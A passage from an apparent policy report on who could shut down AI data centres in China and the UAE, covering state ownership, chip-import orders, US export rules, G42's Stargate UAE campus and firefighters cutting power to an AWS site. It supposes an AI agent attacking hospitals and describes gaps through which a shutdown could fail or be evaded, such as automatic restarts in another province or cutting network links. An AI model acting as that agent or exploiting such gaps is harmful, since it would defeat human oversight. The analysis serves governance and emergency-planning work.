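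The Party chooses the carriers' top executives through its Central Organization Department, which handles senior appointments across the state. In November 2004 the department reshuffled the heads of all three carriers at once. China Unicom's chairman went to China Mobile, China Mobile's chief went to China Telecom, and a deputy from China Telecom took over China Unicom, even though the companies competed with each other and had foreign shareholders. A second three-way reshuffle followed in 2015. China Mobile's new chairman came directly from the industry ministry, MIIT, where he had been a vice-minister.

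A carrier's chairman is normally also the secretary of its party committee. The person who receives the Party's instructions therefore also runs the company, so an order to stop a server hall would not have to wait for a board meeting. Alibaba's party committee, by contrast, has no documented authority over its cloud engineers.

MIIT licenses the carriers, sets their security rules and can tell them what equipment to use, though it does not own them. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that the ministry had told the carriers to find the foreign processors at the core of their networks and replace them by 2027. The instruction covered individual machines, which shareholder votes rarely do, but it gave the carriers about three years to comply. China's telecommunications regulations also let the ministry commandeer telecom facilities in a major disaster, with the State Council's approval.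 That power is meant to keep important communications open, so to turn machines off the ministry would probably cite the Cybersecurity Law instead, which applies to carriers as it does to Alibaba.

Rank could slow a request down. The carriers' chairmen hold the rank of vice-minister, above the MIIT bureau chief who would probably hear about an AI incident first. Chinese officials can't easily give orders to someone senior to them, so the bureau chief might have to find a minister before anyone called the chairman. Each carrier's provincial subsidiaries run many of the data centres, so an instruction from the chairman has to pass through them to reach an engineer there.

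### One network by 2028

The government plans to give the carriers a larger role. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported on 9 June 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan for a national network of data centres. The network would cost around 2 trillion yuan over five years, funded mostly by government bonds and state investment funds, and would connect scattered data centres by 2028. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites. Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

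The consultancy Trivium China points out in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had already projected investment of about 2 trillion yuan in January 2025, when the NDRC, MIIT and the national data agency published guidelines on data infrastructure. Spread over five years, the investment comes to about $60 billion a year, while the big American cloud companies were due to spend $760 billion in 2026.

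Trivium is right that the money is neither new nor large by American standards, but it is larger relative to Chinese companies' budgets. At 400 billion yuan a year, the programme would spend about three times as much annually as Alibaba's original three-year plan, and that total excludes private companies' spending. Trivium's objection also doesn't affect who would run the sites, which matters more for a shutdown than the cost. If the plan goes ahead, state-appointed managers will control a much larger share of China's AI computing.

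The government may have moved the deadline up to 2028. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* notes that an earlier government programme aimed for a nationwide network by 2030. China Mobile separately plans to triple its AI computing power by 2028 with Chinese chips. According to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), it has signed contracts for AI data centres that would draw more than 7 gigawatts. That is equivalent to 35 sites like the imaginary one in Texas.

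Parts of the network already exist. By the end of June 2026 China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity (an exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second), 177% more than a year earlier. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a national service platform that is gradually connecting the computing platforms of 31 provincial-level regions. More than 200 suppliers offer computing through its marketplace, and over 10,000 companies use it. The platform has collected billions of monitoring records.

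### Could the scheduler take a job back?

The government wants to link data centres partly because many of them have stood idle. Local governments built them in western provinces, where electricity is cheap, and expected state companies and agencies to rent them. The Tom's Hardware article *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* reports that too few customers came and many sites ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity. MIIT responded by working with the three carriers on a central cloud platform that would sell the unused computing power.

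Such a platform needs a scheduler, a program that decides where each job runs. The scheduler tracks which chips each site has and how busy they are. When a customer submits a job, the scheduler looks for a site with enough free chips of the right type and a fast enough connection, then passes the job to the site's own software, which starts it on particular machines. Xiong (2026), in *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*, compares the wider project to a power grid because it moves work from the crowded east to the west, where there is more green electricity.

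Within one data centre, the software that starts a job can nearly always cancel it, and engineers cancel jobs every day. It is less certain that a national scheduler could cancel jobs across the country. Official accounts describe monitoring, coordination and sales, but none mentions cancelling a running job. The idea that a national scheduler could do so is therefore an inference from how scheduling software usually works, and whether it could depends on the scheduler's design.

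If the national platform is mainly a marketplace, it introduces customers to suppliers, and each customer then has an account with the supplier. Officials could prevent new sales by removing a supplier's offer, but jobs already running would continue until the supplier stopped them. If the platform instead has administrator access at each site, it could cancel jobs directly, as OpenAI's Control Room does with the company's own research jobs. Xinhua's references to service providers and computing products suggest a marketplace. Direct control is most plausible within a single carrier, since China Mobile can give itself whatever access it likes and says it is working on scheduling across its own regions.

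Even a scheduler with full access would leave a large gap in coverage, because a company that trains a model in its own data centre has no reason to send the job through a national platform. Private companies develop most of China's most advanced models, and Bloomberg found it unclear how the state network would work with their sites.

Central scheduling could also work against a shutdown. When a site fails, schedulers commonly restart its jobs elsewhere so that customers do not lose work. If officials cut the power to one data centre without telling the scheduler, it might restart the dangerous program in another province, as it would after an ordinary breakdown. Hardware differences would limit this, because programs written for Nvidia's chips do not run on Huawei's without changes. Tom's Hardware expects this incompatibility to hold back the whole network.

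The monitoring may prove more useful than the scheduling. In September 2026 MIIT announced that it had achieved coordinated nationwide monitoring of computing power, and its chief engineer promised to improve it. Records of which sites are busy would narrow the search for a dangerous AI system, though they might not show who is running what. MIIT has not said whether the records identify customers or cover private data centres in the same detail as the carriers' sites.

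### The state's share of the chip industry

The plan's 80% target would make the network depend on a few Chinese chip companies, in which the state has very different positions.

The Chinese state's control is clearest in funding. The finance ministry and other state bodies set up a national fund in 2014 to invest in the chip industry, and China Mobile was a founding investor. The fund's third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan ($51 billion), with the finance ministry as the largest shareholder.

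SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, makes chips that other companies design. Its largest shareholder, with about 14% in 2025, is a subsidiary of a state-owned telecom equipment group, and the national chip fund also has a stake. SMIC says that no shareholder controls it. That is plausible under company law, but officials have influence that does not depend on shareholder votes. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the government had begun intervening in how SMIC's scarce output was divided among customers, giving Huawei priority.

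Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend, and also runs a large cloud. It describes itself as a private, employee-owned company. A trade union committee formally holds about 99% of the parent company, and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds the rest. The researchers Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that employees do not own actual shares, only contracts that entitle them to part of the profits. Chinese trade unions answer to a national federation under the Party, and the researchers wrote that Huawei may in effect belong to the state if its union works like the others. Huawei replied that the committee is just a legal vehicle for its employees' shares. It says employees elect a commission that chooses the board, and the union has no part in running the business.

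The dispute over Huawei's ownership depends on who controls the union committee, and neither side has published evidence that settles it. Ownership matters less for shutdown power than it might seem, because a state owner could replace the board but would still need Huawei's engineers to stop anything on Huawei's cloud. Even if the state does not own Huawei, the company's executives have strong reasons to cooperate, since it relies on state carriers as customers and on SMIC to make its chips.

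None of these positions gives the state a known way to switch off chips that a customer has already installed. Chinese officials have worried that Americans have this power, and in July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip, a model made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips have a kill switch. There is no public evidence of one in Ascend chips either, but Huawei supplies software and repairs for them, and withholding those would make a large cluster harder to run over time.

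### Orders to stop buying

The best-documented orders to China's AI companies concern what they may buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, an Nvidia chip designed for China. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with server suppliers, but told the suppliers to stop after the order.

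Two months later, Reuters reported guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. It went further than the other orders by requiring sites less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips already installed. Officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. At about the same time, The Information reported that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, even though ByteDance is a private company.

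Beijing faced a harder decision over the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip. Washington agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, Chinese officials told some companies to pause their orders and buy the chip only when necessary, while customs officers told shipping agents that it could not enter the country. Bloomberg found in June that shipments had still not begun.

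| When | What officials told companies | Effect on machines already running |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | None |
| November 2025 | Use only Chinese AI chips in state-funded data centres | None at finished sites; unfinished ones had to remove foreign chips |
| January 2026 | Pause H200 orders; customs blocks entry | None |
| August 2026 | Bring in about 10,000 H200s each; keep the rest outside the mainland | None |

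Officials loosened the block in the summer. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). The United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside mainland China. Officials license the imports case by case, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

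By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border with the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that Beijing had still not approved large imports. The chips' owners could not install them on the mainland and were presumably earning nothing from them.

These orders show that Chinese officials can make the country's largest technology companies give up equipment they badly want, often without publishing a rule. They are much weaker evidence that officials can stop computation, because a company could obey them all and still run its finished data centres at full capacity. The removal of chips from unfinished sites comes closest to a shutdown, but those sites were not yet doing useful work.

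### The companies kept asking

The companies remained interested in Nvidia chips after complying. In September 2025, while Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20, Alibaba and ByteDance were seeking assurances that their orders would go through, according to Reuters. A year later MIIT asked large technology companies to report how many of a newer chip, the RTX Pro 5500, they planned to buy. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) read the request as a sign that officials might allow the purchases. By 20 October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

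The request for purchase plans suggests that the ministry negotiates with these companies as well as commanding them. Officials need the companies to build competitive models, and Chinese factories cannot yet make enough good chips for that. This gives the companies an argument, but it would be much weaker in an emergency, when officials would be asking them to stop a dangerous program for a night. It would be stronger against a long halt to training, because the losses would grow every week.

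Some buyers evaded the rules. People familiar with the trade told Reuters that small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The high price means the official block is working, since buyers would not pay it if they could easily import chips. It also means smugglers are being paid well, and officials may not know where the smuggled machines end up.

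### Beijing has the customer, someone else has the building

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. The Wall Street Journal described one case in which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. Their company had rented about 300 servers in a data centre there, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and take the results home.

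Chinese officials have a lot of influence over such a customer because its executives and most of its engineers live in China. The engineers can usually cancel jobs remotely through the cloud company's control plane. If MIIT told ByteDance to stop a job in Malaysia, ByteDance could do it in minutes, just as it would in China.

But the Cybersecurity Law does not cover the Malaysian building. If the company had lost control of its own program, or lied to officials about having stopped it, Beijing could not order the landlord to cut the power. It would have to ask the Malaysian government or persuade the operator, whose contract is with the customer. A Chinese carrier could cut its own link to the site, but the program could still use Malaysian networks. The operator might not know which Chinese company it was serving if the customer had rented through a local subsidiary.

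The United States has been gaining influence over these data centres. In May 2026 BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) quotes an exception under which legitimate data-centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they had "until further notice".

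*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new US rule of 16 November requires suppliers to have a licence for any data centre, in any country, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of how much work chips can do. That equals about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already have such customers get 90 days from the rule's start to obtain a licence.

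A site that fails to get one would have to stop serving its Chinese customers or risk penalties. The rule could therefore end a Chinese company's computing in Malaysia without Beijing's agreement, although the landlord could rent the same machines to someone else. Ninety days is too long to wait in an emergency, but Washington has given foreign landlords a reason to identify their customers and be able to cut them off, which would help if an emergency came.

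The effects were visible within weeks. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.AI, a Chinese model company, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that major releases could take more than a year instead of six months, and Tencent was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. The companies were still waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

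They may struggle to replace what they lose, because Chinese chip production can't keep up with demand. SMIC has faced limits on expanding its output, and the American rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foundries in Taiwan and South Korea. AsiaOne's sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

Both governments' chip policies affect who can shut down Chinese companies' AI computing, in ways neither government seems to have intended. When Beijing tells companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, it helps Chinese chip makers but puts some of the companies' best machines beyond the reach of its own emergency law. Washington's rule pushes the work back into China, where it would run increasingly on Chinese chips, quite possibly in a carrier's building. Beijing can stop the work most easily there, and Washington has almost no way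 to.

### An order to China Telecom

If the AI agent attacking hospitals were running on China Telecom's cloud, in a building the company owns, MIIT, the CAC or the police could order the company to stop it on the same legal grounds as at Alibaba. Unlike Alibaba's chief executive, China Telecom's chairman also has a superior in the appointment system who can end his career.

China Telecom's engineers would carry out the order. They could shut down the agent's servers through the control plane, and if that failed, the company could disconnect the site from the network or cut power to the data hall. The first two steps should take minutes and the third perhaps an hour, although there is no public record of a carrier stopping an AI customer on an official's order. The closest precedent is from 2009, when carriers cut off communications in Xinjiang but left the servers running.

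The chairman of a state carrier has little reason to refuse a shutdown order. The state that owns the company wants obedience as well as profits, and an executive who protected a customer against the Party's wishes would take a large personal risk for no obvious reward. Delay is more likely than refusal, because a provincial manager could lose a promotion for shutting down a hall full of government systems by mistake, and might wait for written confirmation from headquarters. Since one company runs the cloud, the building and the network, that manager could delay the shutdown of all three.

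The customer could complain or eventually sue, but the officials behind the order would decide when the servers restarted, as they would with an order to a private company.

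## The UAE: G42, the Abu Dhabi AI campus and the American conditions

Control of the largest AI site in the United Arab Emirates is split between two countries. The Emirati company G42 is putting up the buildings, and two American companies are due to run the machines inside, which use American chips that require the US government's permission. In China, by contrast, China Telecom can own the cloud, the building and the network at a single site.

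G42 is an AI and cloud group in Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the country's seven emirates.

### The chairman is also the national security adviser

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that he also controls the company. If an AI system on G42's servers became dangerous, the official responsible for national security could directly phone the company's chief executive, Peng Xiao, who works for him.

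The ownership of G42's shares is less clear. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, took a stake in 2020 and gave G42 two technology companies, including the data-centre operator Khazna. The fund did not disclose the size of its holding, according to Hit 96.7's *Abu Dhabi's Mubadala takes stake in local AI company G42*. The American private equity firm Silver Lake invested in 2021, and Microsoft, which calls G42 "the UAE's sovereign AI company", paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in 2024. No public breakdown shows how much belongs to the state and how much to the ruling family, so outsiders cannot tell whether G42 is formally a state-owned enterprise.

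G42's board includes both officials and investors. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists seven directors, including Tahnoon, Xiao and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala. It also lists Jassem Al Zaabi, who chaired Abu Dhabi's finance department when Silver Lake announced its investment, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Silver Lake's co-chief executive, Egon Durban. Smith and Durban could object to a long shutdown, but the chairman doesn't need a board vote to call the chief executive in an emergency.

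There is no public record of Tahnoon ordering G42 to switch anything off. His positions suggest that he could, and they are much stronger evidence of that power than a fund's shareholding alone would be.

### Stargate UAE, layer by layer

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 would lead American partners in building it under an agreement between the two governments, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster named after the data-centre venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank run in the United States.

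mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the Emirati president's website, gives the basic division of work: G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* adds that G42 pays for the buildings. G42 (2025) says that its subsidiary Khazna is developing the site. G42 owns most of Khazna, and MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders* identifies two minority owners, Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI.

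Nobody has announced who owns the chips. The research group Epoch AI judges that G42 probably does and that OpenAI will use them (*OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its directory of large data centres).

| Layer | Who owns or runs it | Basis for saying so |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Unknown | The official announcements name no owner |
| Building | Khazna, a G42 company | Company statement |
| Electricity | Abu Dhabi's state-controlled utilities | Inferred from who runs the emirate's grid |
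| Chips | Probably G42 | Epoch AI's judgement |
| Cloud operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Official announcement |
| Models | OpenAI | Inferred from its role as the user |

Oracle sells cloud computing, so its engineers will probably run the cloud control plane, while OpenAI runs the model service on top. The announcements do not say which company will have administrator access to the machines, or whether G42 will have any. For a shutdown, this access matters more than who owns the chips, because an owner without it can stop its servers only by cutting their power.

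The site was probably not yet running in late November 2026. Epoch AI's entry, updated on 23 November, counted no working capacity. It projected that two buildings totalling 200 megawatts would open in December, with computing power equal to about 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The projection relies on a satellite image from November 2025, when both buildings were partly finished, so the real date could easily differ. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* had put the launch in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

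The rest of the campus may not be built on a single site. Emirati officials reviewed the design after Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states in the war that started in February 2026. The Straits Times reports that, according to four people familiar with the plans who spoke to Reuters, the project will now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and putting the most sensitive systems inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

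Scattering the sites would protect them from drones but make them harder to shut down together, because officials would have to reach several sets of staff and perhaps more than one utility. A single campus would concentrate the load. At full size it could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Losing a smaller load in northern Virginia disturbed a much larger grid, so grid operators in the UAE would be very reluctant to cut off 5 gigawatts at once. Cutting off the first 200 megawatts should be manageable, because they make up only about 1% of national demand.

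### Who may receive chips under the July 2026 rule

The chips need American permission wherever they are installed. BIS changed the terms on 10 July 2026 with a rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries to which exporters can ordinarily ship advanced AI chips without a licence. But BIS kept the licence requirement for the UAE and listed the approved entities that are exempt from it.

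| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
| State-owned corporations; agencies' contractors and grantees | Not under the agencies' approval | – |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 | Yes | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, X.AI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
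| MGX | No, but BIS intends to look favourably on applications | – |

The recipient and all end users must be on the list. The rule also covers transfers within the UAE, so G42 could not legally pass its chips to an unlisted Emirati company without a licence. Khazna has no entry of its own, and G42's entry names only its cloud company, whereas the American companies' approval extends to their subsidiaries. It would therefore be safer for G42 or an American tenant, rather than Khazna, to receive the chips at a Khazna site.

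BIS excluded state-owned corporations from the government's approval, so a ministry's permission does not extend to every company the state owns. A state company can still apply for approval under its own name. The exclusion has an odd effect on shutdown power. The Emirati armed forces can buy advanced chips indefinitely and run them without any American company involved, while the state oil company needs a licence for chips it might well have rented through Microsoft.

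G42's deadline is less strict than some reports suggest, because the company could stay Emirati and still get its chips if Washington agreed. According to the rule's preamble, if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their approval. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser, and BIS has five more days to announce the decision.

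Even if the companies became American, both approvals would still expire on that date unless BIS gave notice otherwise, according to a note in the legal text. The rule does not define a US company, so G42 cannot tell from the text whether it needs an American headquarters, an American majority owner or both.

The rule does not require approved entities to be able to shut down their chips, and it does not give BIS the right to order a shutdown. If G42's approval lapsed, it would need a licence for new chips and for much of the related software and technology, but its existing servers would keep running.

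### An agreement between companies and a window for Washington

American officials had worried for years that China might get access to American chips through G42. G42 removed equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei before Microsoft invested in April 2024, and G42 and Microsoft signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement as part of the deal. Microsoft describes the agreement, despite its name, as a binding framework between two private companies, which they wrote in close consultation with the American and UAE governments. It commits them to meet or exceed American standards on security, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and to check who their customers are.

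The full agreement is not public. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* says it gives Microsoft the right to audit how G42 uses the technology. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* stresses the agreement's binding standards. Neither these accounts nor Microsoft's own account mentions a right to switch off G42's machines, so a breach would probably lead first to a dispute between the companies, or to Microsoft withdrawing its services.

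Microsoft has more direct control over its own servers in the UAE, which its engineers can turn off from abroad. By November 2025 it had installed chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s and had American licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. A broad shutdown would hurt the host government, however, because Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) hired Microsoft and Core42 to build a cloud for public services.

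The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that in February 2026 G42 promised to introduce a framework for tightly controlling the chips in its data centres. Jacob Helberg, a US under-secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture" to let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. He called it "unprecedented", according to TNW, and said it might spread to other members of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains.

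Monitoring of this kind would help in an emergency, when much of the delay comes from finding the right machines. How much it would help depends on what it records, and neither G42 nor Washington has explained that in detail. A system designed to catch Chinese customers might list accounts and locations without showing what each program does, so an approved American customer whose AI agent had started attacking hospitals could look normal in its records. A US official who did notice the attack would still have to ask someone else to stop it.

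### Would an American owner change anything?

G42 was considering selling some of its stock to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in July by Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Bloomberg later reported exploratory talks about a majority stake, according to TNW. G42 could also set up a new company in the United States. The sources said nobody had made a final decision, and G42 declined to comment. Neither G42 nor a buyer has announced a deal.

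American ownership offers less protection than TNW suggests. TNW argues that it is attractive because, unlike a licence, it never needs renewing. But BIS says that approved entities are still subject to its rules on dangerous end uses and users. These include the military-intelligence rule it cited against Anthropic in June, even though Anthropic is an American company.

Selling G42 to an American company would help Washington more than it would protect G42. The American parent would have to obey US courts and agencies, and could order G42's managers to stop a cluster. But the engineers would still work in Abu Dhabi, in buildings that the Emirati state could enter at any time. Tahnoon might also keep the chairmanship, or special rights like those China's government holds through its golden shares. After the sale, Washington's power to shut down a cluster would depend on who held the administrator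 passwords.

### What Washington can reach today

Washington has the strongest hold on future growth. The United States cleared G42 to buy 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300-class systems in November 2025, a fraction of the 500,000 advanced chips a year the partnership could allow. Commerce could revoke G42's approval, refuse licences or let April 2027 pass. It could also add G42 to its list of restricted foreign buyers, and American suppliers would then stop sending parts and software. Large clusters need both regularly, so G42's machines would become less reliable over months.

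The American companies on site give Washington a second source of power. Commerce could send OpenAI and Oracle letters like the one it sent Anthropic. Its legal argument might be stronger than it was in June, because OpenAI would plainly be sending a model's weights abroad if it put them on servers in Abu Dhabi. A licence requirement fits the next model or update better than weights that are already there, but OpenAI would be unlikely to contest the requirement during an emergency. The president could also declare a national emergency and use sanctions law to bar American companies from dealing with G42.

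Neither power works on chips that G42 has installed and runs itself, for example in Core42's cloud. The US government can threaten to withhold future chips, and Tahnoon may well decide that complying is worth it. But no American employee has login access to the machines, and the chips have no known kill switch, so if G42 refused, they would keep running until Emiratis turned them off.

### The day firefighters cut Amazon's power

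During the Iran war, a host country's authorities stopped an American company's data centre. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Amazon's cloud region in the UAE has three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with separate power and networking.

On the afternoon of 1 March, objects struck a data centre in one zone and started a fire. Amazon wrote in its status log, reproduced in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), that "the fire department shut off power to the facility and generators." Nearly five hours after its first public alert, Amazon was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on. The log lists both 4 p.m. and 4:30 p.m. local time as the start of the event, so it doesn't establish how quickly the firefighters acted.

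Amazon at first would not say what the objects were. It later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a third strike had damaged one in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility.

A second UAE zone lost power the next morning. Amazon's log does not say whether firefighters, the strike or something else cut it. The cloud was built to survive the loss of one zone but not two, and the effects spread:

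- customers could not start new servers anywhere in the region;
- the main storage and database services returned large numbers of errors;
- the web console and command-line tools that customers use to manage their machines stopped working properly.

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also went down. The bank attributed the outage to a regional IT disruption without directly blaming Amazon, according to webhosting.today's *Fire and power cuts at an AWS data centre in the UAE* (2026).

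Servers already running in the third zone mostly carried on. In an AI emergency this would be dangerous, because cutting the power to two buildings could leave an agent running in a third, with its owner unable to log in and stop it. Amazon's own engineers may have kept access through internal tools, but no such tools appear in the log.

Amazon first predicted that recovery would take several hours, then at least a day, but the outage lasted far longer. The console was working again by 3 March, with some errors. On 15 September, more than six months after the strikes, Amazon said that it could not restore data held only in the first zone, where firefighters had cut the power. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, adds that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment and promised an update within months.

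Drones, fire and the water used to put it out caused most of that loss by wrecking equipment. The firefighters' power cut alone would probably have ended within hours or days. Their actions are still the best available evidence of who has physical control. They stopped the building's generators, which a distant utility could not have done, as well as its grid supply. They did not need Washington's consent, and one of the world's largest companies had to wait for local permission to restart.

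The order was easy to obey, though, because the building was on fire and Amazon wanted help. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if an Emirati official asked an American company to stop a working, profitable data centre.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map showing the site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. A foreign military could therefore also take the site offline, though it could not bring it back online.

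### A stop order from Abu Dhabi

If the AI agent from the earlier examples were attacking hospitals from Stargate UAE once its first 200 megawatts were running, Tahnoon or another senior official would probably order the shutdown. The public announcements about the site don't specify who may give that order or under which Emirati law. In an emergency this might hardly matter, because firefighters and police already have authority over dangerous premises, and few companies in Abu Dhabi would ask Tahnoon, the president's brother, for the legal basis of his order.

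Xiao would take the call, but G42 is not due to operate the software, so his staff would have to ask OpenAI to stop the agent or Oracle to suspend its servers. OpenAI could stop the agent within a minute if it had extended something like Control Room to the site. Oracle would need minutes to suspend the servers. Both would presumably want to help, because an attack on hospitals from their cluster would be a disaster for them.

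If the Americans could not stop the agent, or took too long, Khazna's staff could cut power to the hall in perhaps an hour, without needing a password. The new design may slow this down, because officials want to add backup power and cooling to help the site survive an attack.

OpenAI and Oracle could protest and move their work to other countries. Microsoft's and Silver Lake's directors could complain to Tahnoon. But none of them could turn the site's power back on without Abu Dhabi's agreement.

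### A stop order from Washington

An American order would start with a phone call from the White House or the commerce secretary to OpenAI and Oracle. OpenAI complied over GPT-5.6 after only a request, so it would probably agree at once to stop an attack on hospitals. If OpenAI refused, the government could follow with a letter under export law.

The two companies' engineers could carry out the order from the United States in minutes. They would stop the agent but leave the building, the power and the chips untouched. The order's recipients could sue in an American court, and Commerce could lift the restriction at any time, as it did for Anthropic. OpenAI would still need Abu Dhabi's cooperation to resume work at the site.

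The same call would be much less effective if the agent ran on servers that Core42 operated. American officials would have to ask Tahnoon or the Emirati government. Tahnoon would have good reasons to agree, since G42 wants its approval renewed and hospitals in his own country might be under attack. The request could still take hours if Emirati officials wanted to see the evidence first.

American officials might hesitate to threaten G42, since the UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and helped it during the Iran war. At the February hearing, Democrats also pointed out that a firm linked to Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Helberg denied that the purchase had influenced the chip approvals, and TNW notes that no one has found any improper conduct.

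### If the two orders conflict

Washington might want to halt a model that Abu Dhabi considered safe and had built its public services around. OpenAI and Oracle would almost certainly comply and stop the model, even if Tahnoon objected, because their headquarters, most of their assets and their largest customers are in the United States.

G42 might be able to keep using the site. If Khazna cut the outside network connection before the American command arrived, the servers could keep running beyond OpenAI's reach, unless their software needed regular permission from abroad. G42 could also wipe the machines and install a freely available model, which might take days or weeks. G42 is itself an approved entity until April 2027, so the list would not obviously forbid this. To stop G42, Commerce would need to withdraw the approval or use its end-use rules, and it would surely do so. G42 would then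 have one working cluster but probably could not buy another.

If Abu Dhabi wanted the site shut down and Washington wanted it kept running, Khazna could cut the power and no American official could restore it. OpenAI could restart the work in Texas or elsewhere if it had spare chips, so the shutdown would not necessarily end the program.

Either government can therefore stop a cluster that Americans operate in an Emirati building, and the cluster needs the cooperation of both to run normally. This makes Stargate UAE easier to stop than a site where a shutdown depends on one reluctant official, but also easier to stop by mistake or in a trade dispute. Only Abu Dhabi can stop the clusters that G42 runs itself. The monitoring system would let Washington observe those clusters but not shut them down.

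## Saudi Arabia: Humain and the Public Investment Fund

The ownership of Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, is easier to trace than that of G42. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, run a cloud and develop AI models. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both the fund and the company.

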